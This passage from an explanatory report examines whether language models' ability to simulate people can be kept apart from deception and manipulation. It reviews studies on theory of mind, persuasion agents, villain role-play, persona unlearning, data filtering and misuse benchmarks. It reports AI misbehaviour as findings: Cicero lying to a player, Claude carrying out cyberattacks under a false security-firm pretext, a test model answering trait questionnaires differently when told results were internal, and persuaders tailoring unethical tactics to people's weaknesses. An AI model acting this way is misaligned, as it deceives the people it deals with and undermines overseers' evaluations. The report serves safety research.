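| Explanation | 30% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Familiar sender | 60% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Deadline | 40% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The trusting Rosa is far less willing to move her savings than to take a tablet, but the style of the message affects her in the same way. Asking for her savings divides the odds of success by 30, whatever the style. A 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1, falls to odds of 0.05 to 1, or 4.8%. All three odds shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. A swindler who copies the pharmacy's best style will succeed more than three times as often as one who sends an explanation.

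Suppose Rosa's bank has warned her that scammers pose as people she knows and invent deadlines. She still listens to the nurse about her tablets, but she is suspicious of any message about money that comes from a familiar name. A swindler who copies the pharmacy's ranking of the three messages would now pick the one least likely to work on her.

The ranking is sure to carry over only if each style has the same effect whatever the request. The swindler needs that assumption only if the simulation is limited to medicine. If M also predicts responses about money accurately, the swindler can test the savings messages directly and find that the forewarned Rosa is most likely to fall for an explanation.

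The argument is therefore strongest for a general simulator, one that is accurate for any message and any response. Projects such as Centaur and OdysSim aim for broad coverage, but nobody has built a simulator that general. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, found that even the leading models of the time had limited ability.

### The argument from theory of mind

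A related argument applies to simulations that converse. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) takes it from developmental psychology. To mislead someone on purpose, a deceiver must make that person's false belief part of a plan, which requires the ability to represent what other people believe. The same ability plays a role in empathy and lets speakers fit their words to what a listener knows, so a tutor needs it too.

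Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, calls theory of mind "dual-use" because a system with more of it can better understand and satisfy people's goals, cooperate with them and help them settle conflicts, but a system also needs it to manipulate and deceive them. One of Ward's examples is Cicero, an AI that Meta trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Cicero told another player that it was slow to reply because it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

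*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress towards human-level AI, lists cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion together as social skills. It adds that deception and persuasion could be harmful depending on the context. Under this framework, a system that could not deceive would lack one of the abilities expected of a generally intelligent system.

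Studies of people mostly support the idea that the same ability can serve both useful and harmful ends. *In Others' Shoes* (Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2014) found that people can use theory of mind to pursue either their own interests or other people's, depending on their aims. Deception can also be kind, and *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found, in 109 children aged three to five, that lying to help someone else was related to understanding false beliefs.

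Other findings suggest that the overlap is incomplete. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 young children three times over about eight months. Understanding what other people want and know predicted later lying, but understanding false beliefs, the part of theory of mind on which the argument depends, did not. In a brain-imaging study, Lissek, Peters and colleagues (2008) showed people cartoons of social encounters and found that cooperation and deception engaged different subsets of the brain areas involved in theory of mind. However, these volunteers were watching deception rather than practising it, and a language model need not be organised like a brain.

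### Training an agent to model its partner

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what theory of mind adds to a model's social skills. Its agent, ToMA, takes part in simulated encounters in which each side has a private goal. In one, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, and one wants to share it while the other wants to keep it.

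To create training examples, the researchers stopped such conversations early and had the model write two guesses about what the participants believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, and two possible replies for each guess. The software played out each of the four replies for up to four more turns against another model, and a third model scored from 0 to 10 how far each side had achieved its goal. The researchers then trained the agent on the guesses and replies that led to the best scores.

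They tested it on 450 conversations covering 90 scenarios, with a language model as the judge. The relationship score, from −5 to 5, measures whether the encounter helped or harmed the relationship between the two characters.

| Model | Goal, before training | Goal, ToMA | Relationship, before training | Relationship, ToMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.25 | 6.84 | 0.97 | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.26 | 7.67 | 2.07 | 2.70 |
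| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.11 | 7.48 | 0.27 | 2.37 |

Much of the improvement in goal scores came from training on successful replies. Models trained on the replies without the guesses scored 6.60, 7.43 and 6.88, so the guesses added between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The agent gained most in conflicts, where one side's success tends to be the other's loss.

In those tests, both sides were copies of the same model. The researchers also paired the trained 7-billion-parameter agent with four untrained partners of different sizes on the hardest scenarios, and compared it with an untrained version instructed to write down its guesses. The average score of the two sides was higher with the trained agent for every partner. But the published averages imply that the two larger partners scored slightly lower with the trained agent than with the untrained one. With the largest partner, the agent gained about 0.4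 points and the partner lost about 0.3. The judge's scores varied by about 0.1 between runs, so these small differences are uncertain.

The goal of the training takes up a single line:

score = ½ × (agent's goal + partner's goal)

An operator who wanted a more selfish agent could delete the partner's half and keep the rest. Hwang and colleagues name tutoring and counselling as uses for the ability, and political persuasion and scams as risks.

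Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained something close to the selfish version. Their persuader, a 3-billion-parameter model, lists likely objections to its claim, and a small additional program estimates how far the listener agrees with each one. Training rewards only movement towards the persuader's claim. The Qwen version shifted listeners' agreement by an average of 17.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.6 for the same model trained without the theory-of-mind components. With a Llama model, the figures were 24.4 and 21.8. The listeners were language models and the task differed from Hwang's, so the two studies don't form a controlled comparison. But the results do show that modelling the other side can help an agent whether or not its training takes the other side's interests into account.

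### Persuasion without much theory of mind

However, a model may not need theory of mind to influence people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The listener lacks some facts. Revealing two particular facts wins the listener over, but revealing everything leads them to a different proposal. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted, and in others it had to ask.

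The researchers compared how well people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, could persuade a listener. In the first experiment, the listener was a bot that considered only the facts and its assigned preferences, and never volunteered information. Later experiments used human listeners, who first played an assigned role and then acted on their own views. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

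| Listener | o3, must ask | People, must ask | o3, told | People, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot was thinking, it did no better than chance. With human listeners, it succeeded about half the time while asking hardly any questions. In the role-playing games it asked 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts on average, which fits the other evidence that much of persuasion comes from supplying information. Some of the human results come from only about 20 games, and newer models may be better at finding out what a listener thinks.

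These results weaken the theory-of-mind argument, but they don't suggest that the technology is safer. If a developer found a way to limit a model's theory of mind, the model might become worse at tutoring and counselling but keep much of its persuasive power.

### Ability and tendency

One reply to the claim that these capabilities are inseparable is that a system can have an ability without using it. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. Most nurses, for example, could deceive their patients but don't. If developers can train a model to be reliably honest, they don't need to remove its ability to deceive.

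This reply works best for a conversing simulation that its developer still controls, because the model writes each message and can refuse. It hardly applies to a predictive simulation like M, which only supplies probabilities, often in response to requests that look like ordinary market research. Anyone with a copy of a model can also change its tendencies through steering or further training.

Some beneficial uses also need a model that will deceive. A simulated patient who always admits to drinking gives a student doctor poor practice. *HumanLLM* (2026) trains models to reproduce human psychology, including irrational biases and antagonism, and acknowledges a "fundamental tension" between this realism and safety. A developer could train a model to lie only within an agreed exercise, but the model would have to recognise whether an exercise is real, and operators can lie about that. *AVCORP*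 (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which attackers told Anthropic's Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm testing defences, and Claude then carried out their cyberattacks.

### Accuracy in one domain

A simulation may be accurate about tablets and wrong about savings, as it was for the forewarned Rosa. Real systems show similar gaps. The theory-of-mind components in *ToMAP* made the Qwen-based persuader more persuasive with the listener used in training and with one new listener, but less persuasive with another. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) notes that earlier simulations mostly covered areas with visible outcomes, quick feedback or clear goals. The paper considered it unclear whether such simulations could reproduce people's attitudes and behaviour on security and privacy. A fraudster would want to predict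 that behaviour, such as who will share a password.

A narrow simulation protects people only if it leaves out the behaviour that someone would need to predict to harm them. The graduation model is narrow but offers no such protection, since planners and attackers are interested in the same crowd. The deportation example is more hopeful, because a simulation limited to how immigrants respond to housing support might be little help in predicting how they would respond to a raid.

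A simulation that runs on a general language model is also hard to limit to one subject. The pharmacy may instruct its model to answer only as a patient discussing tablets, but someone who takes over the system can ask about savings instead. The pharmacy's tests on medical questions cannot rule out that the simulation also works for questions about money.

### Data, access and reach

Even a perfect M is useless without information about x and a way to deliver m. In Moore's experiments, telling o3 what the bot knew and wanted raised its success rate from 6% to 65%. In the games that used people's own views, such information raised it from 43% to 94%, but this increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added back more of the games they had excluded.

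The information needed to imitate someone can be easy to get. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) found that, after further training, models could imitate a user's comments well from five to ten examples. It warns that an impersonator could collect these from public posts without breaking into any account. This finding matters more for impersonation than for choosing messages.

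Delivering the message is another obstacle. Rosa's pharmacy can text her from a number she recognises, while a swindler must get past spam filters and her bank's checks on large transfers. These obstacles hinder outsiders much more than they hinder a government, an employer or a social network, which often has both the data and a way to reach people. In the deportation example, the government running the simulation would also command the officers who act on it. Limits on data and reach can reduce harm, but they do not make the simulation less useful to someone who has both.

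### What defenders gain

Better simulations can also help people resist deception. Saad and colleagues argue that spotting a deceiver takes theory of mind too, since the listener has to ask what the speaker wants them to believe, and why. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the liars in a version of Avalon, a game in which two of the five players secretly sabotage the others. The training data included notes on what each player seemed to believe and, for strong suspects, what they wanted others to think.

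On 25 new games with dialogue written by language models, the best version of this small model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. On 20 games played by people, all the trained versions did better than the untrained model on a score that counts both missed liars and false accusations.

Finding a scammer among ordinary callers is harder than finding a liar in the game, where half of the other players are liars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one call in 1,000 is a scam, and that a detector catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 2% of honest calls. Out of 1,000 calls, it will flag about 20 honest ones and, on average, 0.9 scams. Only about 4% of its warnings will be right, so people may soon ignore them.

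Simulations could also help people practise resisting deception, for example if a bank let customers train with a simulated scammer. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that games with deceptive AI can teach people to question sources, notice inconsistencies and resist manipulation. It compares the effect to inoculation but does not report a trial. A simulated scammer would have to be convincing to be useful for practice, and a real scammer could use the same system on victims. Those who defend simulations on these grounds therefore accept that the useful and harmful capabilities are inseparable and argue that the benefits justify the risks.

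### In principle, in practice and on balance

"Inseparable" can mean that nobody could ever build the useful capability without the harmful one. This is true of a general simulator almost by definition, because a simulation that is accurate for every message is accurate for the swindler's messages. But some narrow simulations can be useful without helping the swindler. For example, the pharmacy's results for the forewarned Rosa were useful to the pharmacy but misleading to the swindler.

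"Inseparable" can also mean that nobody has managed to separate the capabilities yet, which is a claim about current methods that a successful experiment could overturn. Ward suggests that developers could also favour skills that reliably benefit society over dangerously dual-use ones. Examples include trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what a system has observed. A model would still be able to deceive, but these tools would make honest claims easier to check.

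Whether a simulation does more harm than good is a separate question. Among people like the trusting Rosa, switching from an explanation to a familiar sender gets 300 more patients in every thousand to take their medicine, and about 34 more people in every thousand to hand over their savings to swindlers. Which effect matters more depends on how many people the pharmacy and the swindlers each reach, how much the medicine helps, how much the victims lose, and what the swindlers would have done without the simulation. Swindlers have long posed as people their victims know, so this particular result would teach them little.

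## What happens when developers try to keep only the useful capability?

Developers have tried to keep only the useful side of human simulation by training a model to behave well, leaving harmful text out of its training data, or editing a trained model to remove a trait. For social behaviour, these methods have so far made harmful behaviour harder to elicit, but they have not removed the underlying ability. They can also make the model worse at simulating realistic people, who are sometimes selfish, rude or dishonest.

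### Why well-behaved models play poor villains

Companies train their assistants to be honest and kind, which might make them bad at imitating people who are neither. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: heroes such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains. They gave each model a description of the character and the scene, told it to perform as an expert actor, and had it continue the story.

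Another language model listed every point where the performance did not fit the character and rated how serious it was, from 1 to 5. The researchers combined these ratings into a score:

score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. Including T compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a long scene. A character who speaks ten times and makes two mistakes, rated 3 and 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7.

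Across 18 versions of leading models from 2025, the average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so the models struggled even with characters who were merely selfish. Among villains, the traits with the largest average penalties included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In a scene where two rulers try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, a Chinese model with the best villain score, had them keep trying to outwit each other.

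Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' weaker performance as villains. The Claude models, known for strong safety training, did rank lower at playing villains than at general conversation, but the researchers did not compare any model before and after such training. Their figures for individual traits also fit the explanation only loosely. For instance, loyal heroes had a slightly higher average penalty (3.43) than manipulative villains (3.39).

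The judge may be responsible for part of the drop. In *HumanLLM*, three human experts and a language model rated how faithfully characters were played in the same 100 scenarios. The experts gave an average of 83 out of 100 and the model gave 65, partly because it marked down realistic but unpleasant behaviour. One role called for the character to defensively blame another group, and the model gave that character 5 out of 100 for doing so, citing a lack of empathy. The model's rating method came from the same earlier project whose scoring approach Yi and colleagues followed. When the model instead answered a checklist of specific questions about each character, the correlation between its scores and the experts' rose from 0.61 to about 0.9.

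Even if the whole drop is real, it offers little protection against fraud. In a romance scam, the model plays a kind and attentive partner, the sort of character models play best. The operator plans the deceit, so the model doesn't need to play a deceitful character. Writers, game designers and anyone training staff to deal with liars lose the most when a model cannot play a convincing liar.

### Training a model to play unpleasant people

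Developers can make a model better at playing villains by training it on more villain characters, but this may make the model less safe. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first looked for this trade-off across nine models and reported finding it in all of them. This part of their evidence is weak because they converted each model's safety and role-play scores into two shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for safety necessarily means a smaller one for role-play.

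In their next, more informative experiment, they identified 21 villains among the 95 characters in a role-play dataset and trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures in which villains supplied between 0% and 50% of the dialogue. As the villains' share rose, the model reproduced characters' knowledge and style better but scored lower on safety tests for offensive language and bias.

The researchers then tried to reduce the trade-off. They trained the model to write two target scores before each reply, one for safety and one for staying in character, and then to write a reply that matched them. This lets the model speak freely as a villain about most things but be more careful when a question touches on the villain's crimes. In a second step, they generated extra replies to questions closely related to the villains' stories, kept the safer ones and trained the model on those too. The table shows average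 scores out of 100.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, role-play | Llama 3 8B, safety | Mistral Nemo 12B, role-play | Mistral Nemo 12B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play training | 59 | 55 | 67 | 65 |
| With target scores | 62 | 59 | 71 | 68 |
| With target scores and extra villain examples | 63 | 65 | 64 | 72 |

Target scores improved both qualities in both models, so some of the original trade-off was avoidable. But the extra examples lowered the Mistral model's role-play quality by 7 points, leaving it worse at playing characters than after ordinary training. The safety averages cover only multiple-choice questions about offensive language and bias, so a model could do well on them and still be very good at manipulating people.

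A sample conversation shows how making a villain safer can weaken his character. When a user asks a villain who thrives on chaos whether he feels remorse, he says that he never targets innocent people for fun. This reply is less alarming, but odd for such a villain.

*HumanLLM* instead trains models to have human flaws. Its designers compiled 100 personality traits and 144 other psychological patterns, such as the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice us. Language models then wrote 11,359 scenarios in which several of these patterns reinforce or oppose one another. For example, a normally assertive character might give in to group pressure. The dialogue includes the characters' private thoughts as well as their words and actions.

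The researchers used checklists to score the trained models on a scale from −100 to 100. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score for expressing individual patterns from 19 to 26, and its score for combining them believably from 54 to 70. They trained another copy on general instructions and ordinary role-play dialogue, without the new scenarios, and its scores fell from the same starting points to 9 and 31. The researchers suspect that this material reinforced the habits of a helpful assistant, which interfere with playing biased or emotional people. If so, a developer can make a model worse at simulating people without trying to make it safer.

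The team expects a model that has learned how authority, reciprocity and conformity influence people to be better at social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. The team did not measure this, so the tension it describes between simulating people accurately and keeping a model safe rests on reasoning rather than experiment. It advises against using its models for political messaging or automated negotiation, and recommends further safety training before any use outside research. But it released the models publicly, so whoever downloads one decides whether to follow that advice.

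Safety research sometimes needs a model with harmful traits. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI agents, trained an open model to have a manipulative and callous personality. On a questionnaire, the model reported few such traits under standard conditions and many more when it was told that the results were only for internal use. A developer who removed these traits from every model would lose a tool for testing safety, and could not rely on a questionnaire alone to confirm that the traits were gone.

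### What post-training leaves in place

A finished assistant rarely shows harmful traits by default, but post-training may not have removed them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions from the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. They also examined what each stage of post-training changed. In these stages, the model first imitates sample answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises tasks whose results software can check.

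The first stage made steering less effective only for impoliteness. The second made steering towards evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) less effective, and the third made little further difference. The early directions kept working even though they were only roughly aligned with those at the end of pretraining. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0.

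These results show that ordinary post-training makes a trait less prominent but leaves a way to bring it back. They do not show that the assistant is secretly evil or would act that way without steering. A different kind of training might still erase a trait, since OLMo-3's developers were not trying to erase one. The outcome may also vary between models. In Apertus-8B, a second open model, evil directions from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant, although directions for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept working.

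Developers also could not get a model that was funny but not cruel by stopping training early, because the harmful trait appeared first. The direction for evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of OLMo-3's pretraining. The researchers suggest intervening during pretraining, for example by filtering the data, but they did not test this.

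An operator can also make a model behave less safely without access to its internal activity. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) set models' Big Five traits using adjective prompts developed by Serapio-García and colleagues. They then gave the models standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and moral judgement, and reported detailed results for GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

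Low conscientiousness had the largest effect of any single trait. It lowered scores on the safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points and substantially reduced scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. High extraversion lowered scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but had little effect on MMLU. Improvements were smaller. High conscientiousness raised scores on questions about moral duties by 3.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.9 for Llama 3 70B, but slightly lowered them for Llama 4.

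The researchers also tried a combination of traits modelled on psychology's "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. On a test of everyday moral judgement, GPT-4.1 lost 26 points and Llama 3 70B lost 22, while their MMLU scores fell by less than 3. This is a kind of separation, but in the wrong direction, since the models stay competent while their moral judgement gets worse.

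The size of these effects should be treated with some caution. A model told to be careless may give wrong answers because they fit the prompted persona, so a lower score does not mean that it has lost the knowledge. One of the "safety" tests measures hazardous scientific knowledge, so a lower score on it would normally count as safer. The results are also hard to reconcile with one another, because low conscientiousness caused large MMLU losses by itself but not as part of the dark combination. Fitz and colleagues used essentially one style of prompt and acknowledge that small changes in wording could matter.

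### Leaving harmful text out of the training data

If a model never learns something harmful, nobody can draw it out with a prompt. Leaving harmful material out of the training data works fairly well for scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents, while another used a small language model to keep some harmless ones.

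The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about those topics, while safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training. One clear weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

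In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and pieces of words from training data instead of whole documents. They tested the method on medicine, a harmless topic. Filtering worked better as models grew. It set back the largest model's ability to learn medicine as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of about 7,000.

Social behaviour has been much harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Two earlier studies had found that models trained on such data were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour with prompts, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that detailed scientific facts come from a small set of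 documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. The other is that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and resist it.

Manipulation seems harder to filter out of training data than virology. A filter can search for the word "pathogen", but a message that makes someone feel guilty may contain only ordinary words. The same page of a novel can teach a model how to comfort a grieving widow and how to exploit her. Removing every instance of lying, flattery and emotional pressure would also remove much of the fiction, gossip and family argument from which models learn how people behave.

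At least one developer currently filters for simpler targets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Removing personal data could make it harder for a model to imitate a private person from what it learned in training, but an operator can still put that person's messages in the prompt.

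*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether writing about AI in the training data affects a model's character, and its tests included dark-triad questionnaires. Post-training removed most of the personality differences between models trained on different data. Models trained on unfiltered data still seemed to score higher on psychopathy, but the researchers considered this inconclusive. So even when filtering changes a trait, post-training may matter more for how the finished assistant describes itself.

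### Unlearning a trait

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove something it has learned. Most research on it concerns facts or copyrighted text. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove whole personas from six open models. The five targets were sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), impolite, apathetic and evil personas. The models were supposed to keep a desirable counterpart to each, such as "honest and supportive" for the sycophant.

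Existing methods often failed in ways that simple measurements would miss. In a trial on Llama 3.1 8B, one method made the model less likely to repeat its earlier rude answers, but the model was still rude in new words. Two other methods seemed to remove much of the rudeness, but only because they had ruined the model's writing. Of 250 replies, a judge could assess 19 from one version and 3 from the other.

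The researchers' own method, PACE, starts by finding a direction for the persona in the model's internal activity, much as in steering. It then trains the weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = max(0, s − s₀ + m) + λ × (1 − cos θ)

Here s measures how far the model's activity points towards the persona just before it answers a prompt requesting that persona, s₀ is the same measurement in the original model for a prompt requesting the counterpart, and m is a safety margin. If s is 5, s₀ is 1 and m is 1, the first term is 5, and it reaches zero only when training has brought s down to 0. The second term covers all the activity except the persona direction. It is small when θ, the angle between this remainder and the counterpart's, is small, which helps the model keep giving sensible answers. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

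The next table shows the results for the sycophantic persona in the three smaller models. A forgetting score of 100 means a judge saw no trace of the persona when the model was prompted to show it. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

| Model | Forgetting, before | Forgetting, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 65.8 |
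| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.5 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 71.6 |

Impoliteness disappeared in all three models, but their general ability fell by 2 to 5 points. The edit to the Llama model mostly lasted through five-turn conversations, and the model stayed polite in four other languages. More persistent prompting partly restored some personas. When another model made five attempts per question to bring out sycophancy, the forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5. The score for the evil persona was still 91.5.

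This is the best evidence that developers can suppress a harmful social trait and keep a useful model. It is less encouraging for human simulation, because the tests checked that the model could still play the desirable counterpart, but not that it could play a wide range of other people. A company that trains shop staff with simulated customers needs some of them to be rude, so removing impoliteness would remove part of what it wants. The five personas also don't include a warm, believable character with a hidden purpose, which is the persona that matters most in fraud.

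Removing one trait can affect others, sometimes for the better. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model away from sycophantic answers it had generated itself, and reports that the model became more creative as a side effect.

Training for a pleasant trait can also have unwelcome effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth increased the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. A developer building a comforting companion could make it more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a hint that traits are also connected inside OLMo-3, where the directions for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pretraining. Developers may therefore be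 unable to change one trait without affecting others.

### When the weights are public

Developers have partly separated the useful capability from the harmful one in models that they run on their own computers. They can combine post-training with checks on inputs and outputs, and most users will get a model that is helpful and reluctant to do harm. It is uncertain how much fidelity this loses. The loss may be as large as the 0.6-point gap between heroes and villains in Yi's tests, or much smaller if the judge scored the villains unfairly low.

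Publishing a model's weights takes away much of that control, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the checks or retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Filtering the training data withstands such changes best, but its success so far has been with scientific knowledge. Li and colleagues count a persona as forgotten if prompts cannot bring it out. Their attacks varied the prompts, the conversation length and the language, but did not alter the edited weights. A suppressed persona would probably return after retraining, since retraining quickly undoes other safeguards added late in development, but this is an inference from research on different methods.

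Retraining a model to manipulate should also be easier than retraining it to help with biology. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring filtered biological knowledge may be finding good data. The materials they used for their attacks and tests had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to create, even though the content was fairly harmless. But novels, scripts and online arguments contain plenty of examples of people deceiving and pressuring one another. *HumanLLM* already includes a large published set of scenarios showing how psychological weaknesses affect behaviour.

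Someone who wants a manipulative model may not need to retrain anything. The top three models in Yi's villain ranking, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, all have public weights. If a developer removes a trait from its next release, people can keep using copies of the old one.

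## How is the potential for misuse tested?

Tests for misuse can measure a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, or its efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with it. A model that keeps trying to make people feel guilty has a high propensity even if everyone ignores it. Researchers use four main kinds of test, and the cheaper ones reveal less about how real people would react.

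| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | How a model describes its own traits | Whether it behaves that way |
| Fixed prompts | How often a model responds badly to a standard set of messages | What happens later in a conversation, and whether the responses influence anyone |
| Conversation with a simulated user | Which tactics a model uses over several exchanges | Whether real people would react as the simulation does |
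| Trial with people | Whether beliefs and choices change | What happens when the stakes are high or the contact lasts for months |

### Personality questionnaires

Questionnaires are quick to run, and psychologists have spent decades refining them for people. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review attempts to use them on models. They note that a model's training data may include the questions. More fundamentally, they question whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person.

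Han and colleagues found that even a consistent score may not predict behaviour. The deliberately manipulative model in *ANCHOR* changed its answers depending on what it was told about how the results would be used. A high score for callousness is therefore a good reason to test a model further, but a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

The risk of misuse depends less on a model's default personality than on the personality an operator can give it. The method of Serapio-García and colleagues can measure how far a prompt shifts a model's personality scores, but not whether the resulting persona would deceive anyone.

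### Fixed prompts

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into something they did not intend, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a long telephone call to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for similar patterns in chatbots. With help from language models, they wrote 660 prompts to draw out six behaviours:

- favouring the developer's own products
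- encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend
- agreeing dishonestly with the user's opinions
- claiming human qualities
- producing harmful content on request
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of them also judged all the answers. The judges found the behaviour in 48% of answers on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

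The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% does not estimate how often users meet them in ordinary use. The test is better for comparing models, since every model gets the same prompts, but an overall score can hide large differences. Claude 3 Opus had one of the lowest averages, at 33%, yet it encouraged friendship in 84% of the relevant answers. Mixtral 8x7B claimed human qualities in 76% of the relevant answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 1%. Scores also depend on the judge. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about Gemini models favouring Google's products.

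Kran and colleagues could not test the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots. This matters for misuse because an operator who wants a manipulative chatbot would write such instructions. The researchers also suggest that developers train models to do better on the benchmark. Such training might remove some dark patterns, but testers would need new prompts to check whether the model had improved generally or had only learned to handle the benchmark's 660 prompts.

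### Conversations with simulated users

Testing whether a model gradually becomes more personal requires more than one reply. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* introduced a test called AnthroBench, in which a Gemini model plays the user in five exchanges with the model being tested. The researchers ran 960 conversations with each of four assistants from 2024, covering friendship, life coaching, career advice and general planning. They measured 14 human-like behaviours, including expressing emotions, claiming to have a body and showing empathy.

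For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations that contained the behaviour showed it only after the first exchange. Single-prompt tests would have missed those cases. A model that had just shown one behaviour was also more likely to show another in its next reply.

The researchers then checked whether the behaviours affect real users. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to show either many human-like behaviours or few. People rated the first version's human-likeness 4.0 on average on a five-point scale, and the second's 3.25. This supports the test as a measure of how human a model seems. But the two versions were made to differ greatly, so users might not notice the smaller differences between commercial products. The experiment also did not measure whether people would trust the more human-like version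 with money.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes PersuSafety, a test with 472 unethical tasks, such as running a financial scam or spreading misinformation, and 100 neutral ones. One model tried to persuade a simulated person, played by GPT-4o, in a conversation of up to 15 turns. Human annotators recorded whether the persuader refused the task. If it went ahead, another model looked for 15 unethical tactics, including deception and threats.

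Of the eight persuaders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, but it used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. Counting only refusals would have made it look the safest. The comparison of tactics is not quite fair, however, because the researchers scored each model only on the tasks it accepted. Claude refused most tasks, so its score may reflect an unusual set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, although human checks found its ratings 92.6% accurate.

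In further tests with four of the models, Liu and colleagues told the persuader about the simulated person's weaknesses, such as anxiety or a tendency to avoid conflict. The models adapted their unethical tactics to the weakness and used them more strongly, even when the goal was neutral. These results on the models' propensity to manipulate suggest that personal data could make an operator's chatbot more manipulative without any explicit request. The results on efficacy are less informative because GPT-4o played the person being persuaded, and it may not respond as a gullible person would.

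### Google DeepMind's trials with people

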